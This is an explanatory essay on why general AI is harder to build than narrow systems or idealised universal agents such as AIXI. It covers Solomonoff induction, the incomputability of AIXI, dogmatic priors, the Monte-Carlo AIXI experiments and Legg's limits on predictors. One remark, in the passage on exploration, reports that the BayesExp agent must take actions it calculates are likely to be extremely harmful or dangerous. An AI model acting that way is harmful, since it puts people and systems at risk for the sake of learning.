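# Why general intelligence is harder to build than narrow systems or idealised universal agents

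## What does it mean to say that general intelligence is the hardest kind to build?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to reach many kinds of goals in many contexts, including unfamiliar ones, with limited computing power, memory and experience. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, and people must rebuild or retrain it before it can do another. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel helped popularise the term AGI in the mid-2000s by making it the title of a book of research papers. Soon afterwards, he made a claim about AGI in the article "The Role of AGI in Cybernetic Immortality" (Goertzel, 2007).

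Much of that article concerns copying human minds into computers, but Goertzel also describes a kind of system that can reflect on itself and can learn and adapt creatively. He complains of "distressingly little research" on such systems. He says this is because the work is "more difficult, pragmatically" than research on narrow AI, and "more difficult mathematically" than research on what he calls totally general AI, meaning idealised agents with unlimited computing power. "It's just hard," he adds. His remark is a few sentences long, so it needs some explaining before anyone can judge it.

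### Three kinds of system

Goertzel's examples of narrow AI are Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and the driverless car with which a Stanford University team under Sebastian Thrun won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race organised by the US military's research agency. He admired both but objected that each did one thing well and had no understanding of context. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, make the same point with a thought experiment. They suggest that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, treats this need for reprogramming after a small change in context or task as the typical mark of a narrow system.

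The opposite extreme from Deep Blue is the totally general system, or universal agent, which does well across all computable environments (a term explained below). Goertzel had in mind the work of Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which he summarises as showing that, on a reasonable mathematical definition of intelligence, arbitrarily large computing resources make arbitrarily great intelligence possible. But the agents in these proofs would need more computing power than the physical universe contains, and no finite computer could exactly run AIXI, Hutter's best-known universal agent. Goertzel still thought the work philosophically important, because it showed him that the real difficulty of AI was getting intelligent behaviour out of the limited processing time and memory available.

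In Goertzel's scheme, AGI falls between narrow systems and idealised universal agents. An AGI can enter a new context and work out on its own how to reach its goals there. It could infer the rules of a game from examples, whereas Deep Blue had the rules of chess built in. It could also pick up the language and customs of a new country, as a person does after moving there. Goertzel conceded that this was "kind of a fuzzy definition".

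General intelligence is harder to build than a narrow system or an idealised universal agent, even though the universal agent handles a wider range of tasks, because each of the other two allows a shortcut. The engineers behind Deep Blue knew in advance that it would play chess, so they could do much of the thinking themselves. A theorist who designs a universal agent can let it consider every possibility, and never has to decide which ones to skip. The designer of a general system can't use either shortcut, because the situations are unknown beforehand and the machine can't try everything once it meets them.

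### Agents, environments and priors

The theory of such systems borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. An agent chooses actions, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they land the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the environment is the apparatus that tosses the coins and pays out. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head shows half the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 every round, which wins an average of 50 cents per round.

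A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer, such as the very short one that prints a trillion zeros. Something is computable if some program can work it out in a finite number of steps. The odds in the coin game are computable even though no program can predict how real coins will land, so a theory restricted to computable environments can still include chance. The classic example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program.

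A prior is the set of weights a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. Suppose the player starts with a weight of 0.9 on fair coins and 0.1 on trick coins that always land heads. The player should first guess 1. Fair coins show two heads only a quarter of the time, so if two heads come up, the weight on trick coins rises to about 0.31. A guess of 2 is now worth about 48 cents a round and a guess of 1 only about 35, so the player should switch. Given the same evidence, a player who began with just 0.001 on trick coins should still guess 1, and should switch only after seeing four double heads in a row.

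With more data, those two players would soon agree. In other cases, several hypotheses fit the data equally well, and the choice between them depends on the prior. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious rule for the *k*th number is 2*k*, which gives 10 next. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers, and it gives 58. People answer 10 because they favour the simpler rule, a habit known as Occam's razor. A prior can build that habit into a machine by giving more weight to simpler hypotheses.

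### Three ways of being hard

"Hard" can mean at least three things here, and Goertzel conflates them in his remark. A system may be hard to specify, meaning nobody can write down exactly what would count as success. It may be hard to run with the available computing power, memory and time. Or it may be hard to check, because people can't easily tell whether a finished system has succeeded.

A chess program is easy to specify because the rules of chess define a win. It's also easy to check by having it play strong opponents and counting the results. Running a strong one took serious engineering and a supercomputer, but such a machine was built, and in 1996 it became the first to win a game against a reigning world champion under normal time controls.

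A universal agent is also easy to specify mathematically. Legg and Hutter define a score for intelligence that adds up the reward an agent can expect in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score. Theorists can prove things about such an agent, but they can't test it, because nobody can run AIXI or calculate the score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the score's incomputability to the halting problem, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the score as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

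The first difficulty in building general intelligence is specifying the goal. Pei Wang, another early AGI researcher, distinguishes several meanings of "general" in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007), an online introduction that he last revised in February 2026. A general system could be one that can solve every problem humans can solve, one that can solve every computable problem, or one that can *try* any problem it can represent. (He also lists "can solve all problems", a goal that critics attack but that no AGI project has proposed.) A good approach to one of these goals may be a poor approach to another. Goertzel accepts that AGI has no agreed precise definition but doubts that this matters much in practice. He points out that biologists have no precise definition of life, yet they still study viruses and create new organisms. He seems right that people can build something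 without defining it precisely, but the lack of a definition makes it harder for them to know when they have finished.

Such a system could run in principle, since human brains do something similar with limited resources, but its generality can only be partial. Goertzel expects every real system to be unacceptably slow at learning some things. A designer therefore has to decide what the system should learn quickly without knowing which situations it will face.

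Testing whether a system is generally intelligent may be the least obvious of the three difficulties. Most intelligence tests are what Legg and Hutter call static, meaning that they measure what somebody knows and can solve now. A general system is supposed to adapt, and testing for that means setting a series of problems, giving feedback after each one and watching for improvement, which takes far more time and interaction. The result can also depend on when the test ends. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 each time. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000.

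A single success is weak evidence of intelligence. In another of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one at a time. The player wins a note for each "yes" until the thirteenth, when the stranger shoots them. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" on the thirteenth offer and live. Such luck averages out only over many different situations, which is one reason to test a general system widely, but there is no agreement on which situations to use. Wang observes that people who announce that an AGI system has some capability have often shown only one instance of it, not general proficiency.

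| Kind of system | To specify | To run | To check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI, such as a chess program | Easy: the rules define a win | Feasible: Deep Blue did it on a supercomputer | Easy: play it against strong opponents |
| Universal agent, such as AIXI | Easy: a mathematical definition exists | Impossible: it is uncomputable | By proof only: nobody can compute its score |
| General intelligence | Difficult: several rival definitions | Difficult: finite computing power, unknown situations | Difficult: no agreed test |

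General intelligence isn't the worst case in every column, because "impossible" is worse than "difficult", but it is the only kind with no easy column. This also explains Goertzel's two comparisons. Narrow AI is easier in practice because its builders know what they are trying to achieve and can tell whether they have achieved it. Universal agents are easier in mathematics because a theorist who ignores the limits on time and memory can define them cleanly and prove theorems about them.

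### Where large language models come in

Goertzel made his claim about fifteen years before ChatGPT's release. Large language models now dominate the field, and they were developed in a way that his three examples don't suggest.

A large language model is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called parameters, that learns to predict text. Developers first break the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The study found that", for example, it might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of others (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Formally, training adjusts the parameters Θ to maximise the sum of log P(*u*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ₋ₖ, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁;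 Θ), where *u*ᵢ is the token at position *i* and *k* is the number of earlier tokens in view. Because no human has to label the text, developers can use enormous amounts of it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens, along with over a billion images.

This stage, called pretraining, yields a base model, which treats an instruction as text to continue and may not carry it out. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. Next, people rank answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace human judgement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes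 a common version in which the model produces several answers to a problem and the checker rewards the correct ones. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason.

To turn the model into an agent, engineers wrap it in a harness, which is ordinary software that passes it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the model might write a command to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the error messages to the model's input, the model proposes a change, and the loop repeats. The model's parameters need not change during this loop. The model can still learn a new task from examples in its input, which is called in-context learning, but it retains what it learns this way only while the harness keeps supplying that information. Such agents can now work for long periods. For example, Anthropic's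 *Claude Fable 5.2* can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

Language models do not fit neatly into the threefold division. They run on real computers, so they are not universal agents, but nobody programmed them separately for each task, the way IBM's engineers programmed Deep Blue for chess. In September 2023 Goertzel still counted them as narrow and proposed the term "closed-scope". In his view, they could handle tasks with examples on the internet, a wider range than any one person's, but could not apply what they had learned to very different contexts. Language models have changed a great deal since then, so both his judgement and the 2007 claim need to be checked against what newer systems can do.

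## Why can a perfect universal agent be defined but not built?

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in the report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. One line of mathematics defines the whole agent, which is largely why Goertzel could call the general case easier than the realistic one.

Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would be enough for perfect chess, because a machine could search every possible game, but not for driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has written down exactly what those problems are. He offers AIXI as the missing definition. If the designer knew the environment, the agent would calculate which actions bring the most reward on average and take them. AIXI has to do the same without knowing the environment, so Hutter borrowed a theory of prediction.

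### Weighing every possible world

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, asked in 1964 how to predict the next item in a sequence without knowing anything about its source. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis. These programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.

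A program for this machine is a string of 0s and 1s, and a program ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). That is the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1 in 8 for a particular 3-bit program and 1 in 1,024 for a particular 10-bit program. Every program gets some weight, but shorter programs get more, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor. The length of the shortest program that produces a given object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*.

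The agent then learns by ruling out programs that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a machine has two levers, and only two programs fit everything the agent has seen so far. The first is 3 bits long and says that the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. The second is 10 bits long and says the same for the first five rounds, after which the levers swap. (Real programs for this would be longer, but only the difference in length matters.) The starting odds are 2^(−3) to 2^(−10), or 128 to 1 in favour of the shorter program. The odds stay the same for five rounds because both programs predict the same rewards. In the sixth round, the agent pulls the left lever and gets nothing. The shorter program predicted a reward, so it is ruled out and all the weight passes to the longer one.

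When data are noisy, the weights should shift gradually, as they did with the trick coins. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) covers this case by treating a noisy environment as a mixture of deterministic ones.

Solomonoff's method makes surprisingly few mistakes. Suppose a program of length *K* produces a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictor always chooses the next bit that has more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong bit drop out, taking at least half of the remaining weight with them. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−*K*), because the true program never drops out. The weight can therefore halve at most *K* times, so the predictor makes at most *K* mistakes. For a rule that takes 10 bits to write down, it makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the sequence. *Bad Universal Priors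 and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives this bound as a known result, but nothing similar holds for agents.

### From predicting to acting

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent's choices affect what happens next. Hutter's formula for the action that AIXI takes in round *k* is:

*a*ₖ = arg maxₐₖ Σₒₖᵣₖ … maxₐₘ Σₒₘᵣₘ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

where the last sum runs over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ.

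The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is the universal machine, and each program *q* is a possible environment. Given the agent's actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the program prints the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. Some of these have already happened, and the rest lie in the future. To give the weight of one possible future, the sum adds up 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) for all the programs whose output matches the past exactly and leads to that future.

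The brackets hold the total reward in that future, from the current round *k* to the agent's last round, *m*. Multiplying each future's total reward by its weight and adding up the results gives the expected (average) reward, apart from a scaling factor that doesn't affect the choice.

AIXI plans by alternating "max" and Σ. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, and each "max" picks the best action given what the agent will know by then. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, while AIXI averages over the possible responses. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

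In the lever example, before the sixth round, the left lever is worth 128/129 for that round, or about 0.99, and the right lever about 0.01, so the agent pulls left. When nothing comes out, the right lever is worth 1 in every remaining round, so the agent switches.

Information has value in the formula because later choices use what the agent has learned by then. An action with a low immediate reward can still rank highest if it may reveal something that leads to high reward later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, therefore describes AIXI as automatically solving the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, though that claim needs a qualification.

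### In what sense AIXI is the best

Hutter proved that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This is true almost by construction, since AIXI is defined to choose the actions that maximise that average. But AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. If AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to 1 for ever, a much cruder agent that starts differently will beat it.

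Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence rests on the same weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) · *V*(π, ν)

Here π is a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does after any history. The sum runs over every computable environment ν, and *V*(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has 128 times the weight of one with a complexity of 10 bits. AIXI has the highest possible Υ because it maximises this sum.

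The guarantee concerns how much experience AIXI needs, not how much computing time. Hutter illustrates the difference with RSA, a common encryption method. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public number that is the product of two large primes, but decrypting it requires the primes. A program that decrypts such messages can be very short, because it only has to factor the public number and then apply a standard rule. AIXI would need only a few rounds of experience to find this program. Running it might take longer than anyone could wait, but the theory doesn't count that time. Hutter regards this separation of data efficiency from computing time as one of the insights that made an elegant theory possible.

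### No program can compute AIXI

Using the formula requires knowing which programs fit the past. Some programs get stuck and never print another symbol, and because of the halting problem, there is no general way to tell a stuck program from a slow one. One can keep running more programs for longer, adding each program's weight when it produces the right output. The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing.

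Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no cleverer method could avoid all this, whichever universal machine one uses. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, somebody could write an environment that uses this program to work out what AIXI would do in every round. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does exactly that. Once the agent does anything else, the reward is 1 in every round from then on.

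This environment is computable, so the prior gives it some weight *w* greater than zero. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so after enough rounds with no reward, its expected reward falls below *w*. But breaking the pattern has an expected reward of at least *w*, because the environment fits all the evidence so far and would then give a reward of 1 for ever. AIXI maximises expected reward, so it would break the pattern, which means the program was not computing AIXI's actions.

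Incomputability comes in degrees, and the mildest is called limit computability. A limit computable quantity has an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a provisional answer. These answers eventually become right, or as close to right as one likes, but nobody can know when. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent that isn't even limit computable would be useless as a guide to practical research.

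Under the standard definition for an agent with an unlimited future, AIXI is not limit computable, although Hutter described it as such in 2012. There are two reasons. First, if two actions have exactly the same value, increasingly accurate estimates will never show whether they are tied or differ by a tiny amount. Second, the definition counts only rewards in futures that never end, and identifying those futures is itself incomputable. The second problem also leads to odd behaviour. If the agent must choose between a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and a tiny reward followed by an eternity of nothing, it takes the tiny reward.

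Leike and Hutter fix both faults by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best and by counting rewards even in futures that end. The resulting agent is limit computable, which means a program can keep revising its choice of action until it settles on an acceptable one. But there is no bound on how long this takes, so an engineer could not use the agent.

Computable agents that score almost as well as AIXI exist. If distant rewards count for little, a table listing AIXI's move for every possible history of the first thousand rounds would come very close to the top score. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle store it, but nobody can work out which moves to put in it.

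### A bounded version

The 2000 report already contained the idea for a computable substitute, which runs every program up to length *l* for at most time *t* per round and takes the best action that any of them proposes. Hutter compares this to monkeys eventually typing Shakespeare. The difficulty is recognising the best action, because an action's true expected reward is as incomputable as AIXI itself.

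In the finished version, AIXI*tl*, each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A program that always printed an enormous number would always be chosen, so Hutter admits only programs with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed the true value. Before its first move, AIXI*tl* generates every string of a chosen length, checks which ones are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the programs they refer to. It then runs all of these programs in every round. Judged by these estimates, AIXI*tl* is at least as good as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

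Choosing each action takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text, about one sentence, but 2^1000 is roughly 10^301. Even if each program ran for a single step, a computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^283 seconds to choose one action. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The search for proofs beforehand takes even longer, because its time doubles with every extra bit of proof length, and proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about.

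The guarantee also has a gap, because AIXI*tl* would ignore a program that played superb chess if no one could prove a useful lower bound on its results. Hutter accepts that the construction moves the problem of AI to another level without solving it in practice, but he considers it progress to have reduced the problem to "(mere) computational questions". On Goertzel's view, those questions were always the difficult part.

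### The choice of machine

The familiar objection to AIXI is that it is incomputable. A less familiar objection, which would remain even if computers were infinitely fast, is that the theory doesn't specify which universal machine to use. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a text depends on its language.

The choice of universal machine matters little for prediction, because any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length. Changing machines therefore lengthens the true program by at most the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter is 200 bits long, the limit on the total number of mistakes rises by at most 200. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no similar guarantee against a bad choice of machine.

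A dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy, however foolish. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves just like the usual mixture of all environments for as long as the agent follows that policy. The first time the agent departs from the policy, the reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever. This environment carries most of the weight because the universal machine is chosen to give it a very short program.

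Experience can't correct such a prior. While the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make exactly the same predictions, so no observation changes the odds between them. The agent could tell them apart only by departing from the policy, but under this prior the expected punishment is too great for it to do so.

Leike and Hutter give the punishing environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. With ε = 0.1, the punishing environment has about 91% of the total weight and the ordinary mixture about 9%. Since rewards never exceed 1, leaving the policy is worth at most 0.09 on average. The agent will therefore stick to the policy as long as its expected reward from doing so is above 0.1.

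Suppose the task is to guess the next bit of a sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the foolish policy gets every third bit right. That policy averages a third of a point per round, which is more than 0.1, so the agent never tries anything else, even though guessing by coin toss would average half a point.

So AIXI balances exploration against exploitation correctly only by the standards of its own prior. The claim in *From AGI to ASI* needs that qualification, and so does the claim that AIXI is optimal. No agent does better than AIXI under AIXI's own prior, but AIXI can score close to the lowest possible when measured with a different universal machine. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the highest possible on *some* version of the Legg–Hutter measure.

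Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any agent there is some environment that rewards its choices and punishes all others. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural machine. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using a short interpreter, though somebody still has to choose the standard. The test is also not very strict, since with ε = 0.1 the dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Under another strange prior, described in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016),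 AIXI*tl* takes no action at all.

A theorist who picks a reference machine in effect decides which situations the agent will learn quickly. The designer of a real general system has to make the same decision, but the mathematics makes the theorist's choice harder to see.

Theorists can reduce the damage by making the agent explore more than it would under its prior alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as though it were true. Another modified agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, provably approaches the best possible reward on average over time, whichever machine one starts from. But BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of success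 by falling into an inescapable trap, since the best possible behaviour inside a trap may be easy to learn. Leike and Hutter left open what a good standard would be.

### An approximation that played Pacman

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) presented what they called the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. They had to replace both the planning and the learning halves of the formula.

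Full planning is impossible except over very short horizons. With 4 actions and 16 possible responses from the environment, there are about 10^18 possible sequences over 10 rounds. Veness and colleagues instead used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that had recently done well in computer Go. The agent simulates a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures, focuses on the actions that have turned out well so far, and averages the results.

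For learning, "A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces all programs with a family of much simpler models, each of which predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. In the experiments, the models could use at most the last 32 to 96 bits, depending on the game. Models that draw fewer distinctions get more weight, which preserves Solomonoff's preference for simplicity. Context tree weighting, a data compression algorithm, averages over the whole family exactly without listing its members.

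The team tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules. In Tiger, for instance, one of two doors hides a tiger (−100 points) and the other a pot of gold (+10). Listening at the doors costs a point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger the gold is worth 30, but the agent starts on a chair, can hear properly only while sitting, and has to stand up before it can open a door. With enough experience and search, the agent came close to the best possible results in eight of the games:

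| Game | Rounds of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
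| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In the poker game, the agent reached the best average possible against an opponent who plays perfectly, 1/18 of a chip per round. But it took five million rounds to do so, even though the deck has only three cards.

The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could sense only nearby walls, food that was close or in its line of sight, and ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which lets Pacman eat them, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

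Hutter called this a practical breakthrough in 2012 and hoped that a variant could learn hundreds of other arcade games. The same program learned very different games, which was unusual at the time, but the team set the memory length and planning horizon separately for each game, so people did some of the adapting. The agent also had no workable version of AIXI's built-in exploration, because it planned only 2 to 12 rounds ahead, too few for most information to become useful. The team instead made it act at random, on at least 90% of moves at the start of training. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

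### How far the theory is from practice

*From AGI to ASI* treats AIXI as the best available account of the upper limit of machine intelligence. Some algorithms approach AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but in their brute-force form they need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. The paper describes research on better approximations as active, but says the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't by itself tell anyone how to build a combustion engine.

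They also point to faults in the ideal. AIXI cannot represent itself, because it is incomputable and considers only computable environments. An average over all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in this one. A large neural network might do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, since AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks grows very wide. Restricting the theory to worlds like ours would require strong assumptions about what those worlds are like.

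Some theorists now see the training of large networks as a rough approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, and this view could eventually connect the two fields. For now, Genewein and colleagues consider the gap between the mathematical ideal and practical deep learning an open problem, and they think people may build superintelligence before anyone closes it.

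## What has been proved about general systems that can actually run?

AIXI has a one-line definition, but no program can compute it. Shane Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable version can be both short and almost as powerful, even for prediction, which is a simpler task than acting. His theorem is the most exact support for Goertzel's remark that general intelligence is harder mathematically than the idealised kind.

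### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next bit. He puts no limit on its time, memory or data. A predictor has learned a sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes, and nobody has to know when it has reached that point.

Some simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an infinite run of 0s, even if a million random bits come first. So it seems possible that a cleverer but still short program could learn every computable sequence.

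No program can learn to predict every sequence that a program can generate, because anyone who has the predictor can build a sequence that defeats it. They write down the opposite of its first prediction, give it that bit as input, write down the opposite of its next prediction, and continue in the same way. Suppose the predictor starts with 0 and afterwards always predicts that the last bit will repeat. The first bit is then 1. The predictor next predicts 1, so the second bit is 0, and then it predicts 0, so the third bit is 1. The sequence alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and the predictor gets every bit wrong even though the pattern is simple.

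A program that prints this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses. If those instructions take 50 bits, a 500-bit predictor must fail on some sequence whose complexity is at most 550 bits. So a predictor that can learn *every* sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of about *n* or more. With the same 50 bits of instructions, a predictor needs more than 950 bits to learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits.

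Guessing at random doesn't help. The sequence can always continue with whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. It runs every program of up to *n* bits in parallel and follows one that matches the data so far. Some of these programs get stuck, and the predictor can't detect which, so Legg includes in it the number of programs that never get stuck. Once that many programs have produced enough output, the predictor stops waiting for the others. For *n* = 1,000, the predictor is about 1,021 bits long, plus a fixed amount for the instructions. Nearly all of that length is used to store the number of programs that never get stuck, which no general method can calculate.

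Solomonoff's predictor has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, but only because it is not itself computable. A predictor that can run must either be complex or be limited in what it can learn. Legg points out that the same applies to agents, because an agent that seeks reward has to predict which actions will bring reward.

### What mathematics cannot confirm

Legg's other main result is that, for any consistent set of axioms rich enough to discuss such programs, there is a value of *n* beyond which the axioms cannot prove any statement of the form "this program learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*". Infinitely many of these unprovable statements are true.

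To see why, suppose that such proofs existed for very large *n*. A program could then generate every possible proof in turn, stop at the first one that shows some predictor to have this ability, and print that predictor. The program would be short, because it would contain only the axioms, the search instructions and the number *n*. Doubling *n* adds about one bit to the program's length but doubles the minimum complexity of the predictor it prints. For a large enough *n*, a short program would therefore print something that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.

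For reasonable choices of axioms and machine, Legg puts the limit at around *n* = 1,000, which is low enough to matter. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. AI research did become mainly experimental, but not because of this theorem.

Given this result, mathematicians cannot prove that a particular program has this very broad ability. Engineers can still build and test such a program, and mathematicians can prove narrower claims about it.

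### Which sequences cause the trouble

The sequences that make Legg's theorem true are extremely slow to compute. He proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit, at least from some point on, takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute. For the hundredth bit, that limit is about 10^30 steps, so it covers any sequence a real computer could generate for long. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each and bases its prediction on the first whose output matches the bits seen so far. There is still a sequence it cannot learn, but computing that sequence requires running the predictor, which takes far longer than the limit allows.

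This predictor is useless in practice, because after 100 bits it would need about 6 × 10^60 steps to make its next guess. A realistic theory would have to limit the predictor's time as well, and then flipping its guesses again produces a sequence it fails to predict. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so if the predictor needs one second per guess, that sequence takes barely more than a second per bit to compute.

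Legg thought the only reasonable way forward might be to restrict both the predictors and the sequences, and perhaps to take into account how fast a predictor learns. He warned that this would be "a much more difficult analysis problem", which is very close to Goertzel's comparison.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to trained models than it may seem. It requires a general predictor to be complex, but people don't have to write that complexity by hand. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can hold 16 billion bits, and a fairly short training program can set them using data. The bits must also be useful for prediction, because a list of random digits is complex too. For any model there is some sequence it fails to predict, but nobody may ever need to predict that sequence.

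### No free lunch

One can average a learner's performance over all cases instead of looking for its worst case. The best-known results of this kind are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997. A small example shows how the version for learning works.

Suppose a learner has studied some examples and must now answer four new yes-or-no questions. There are 16 possible sets of correct answers. Whatever the learner guesses, its score across those 16 possibilities is distributed like this:

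| Correct guesses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possibilities | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

A learner averages exactly 2 whether it finds every pattern in its examples, ignores them, or guesses the opposite of what they suggest.

This holds only if all 16 possibilities count equally. Suppose instead that every example so far has been a "yes", and that there is a 50% chance the answer is always "yes", with the other 50% spread evenly over the 16 possibilities. A learner that keeps guessing "yes" now averages 3 correct answers, while one that switches to "no" averages 1.

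Giving every possibility equal weight means assuming that the world has almost no patterns. A thousand yes-or-no questions have 2^1000 possible sets of answers. There are fewer than 2^900 programs shorter than 900 bits, so together they could produce fewer than one in 10^30 of those sets. The real world must have more patterns than this, because animals have benefited from having brains.

The theorem shows that every successful learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others before the data determine which are correct. Solomonoff's preference for short programs is one example. A general learner therefore needs a bias that suits a very wide range of real problems, and the theorem gives no evidence that such a bias is impossible.

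### General at which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the definition of AGI. It defines an agent as general only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a scoring method and a resource budget. The agent must also meet nine conditions, which include succeeding at most of the tasks, learning new ones with limited practice, benefiting from earlier experience and coping with small changes.

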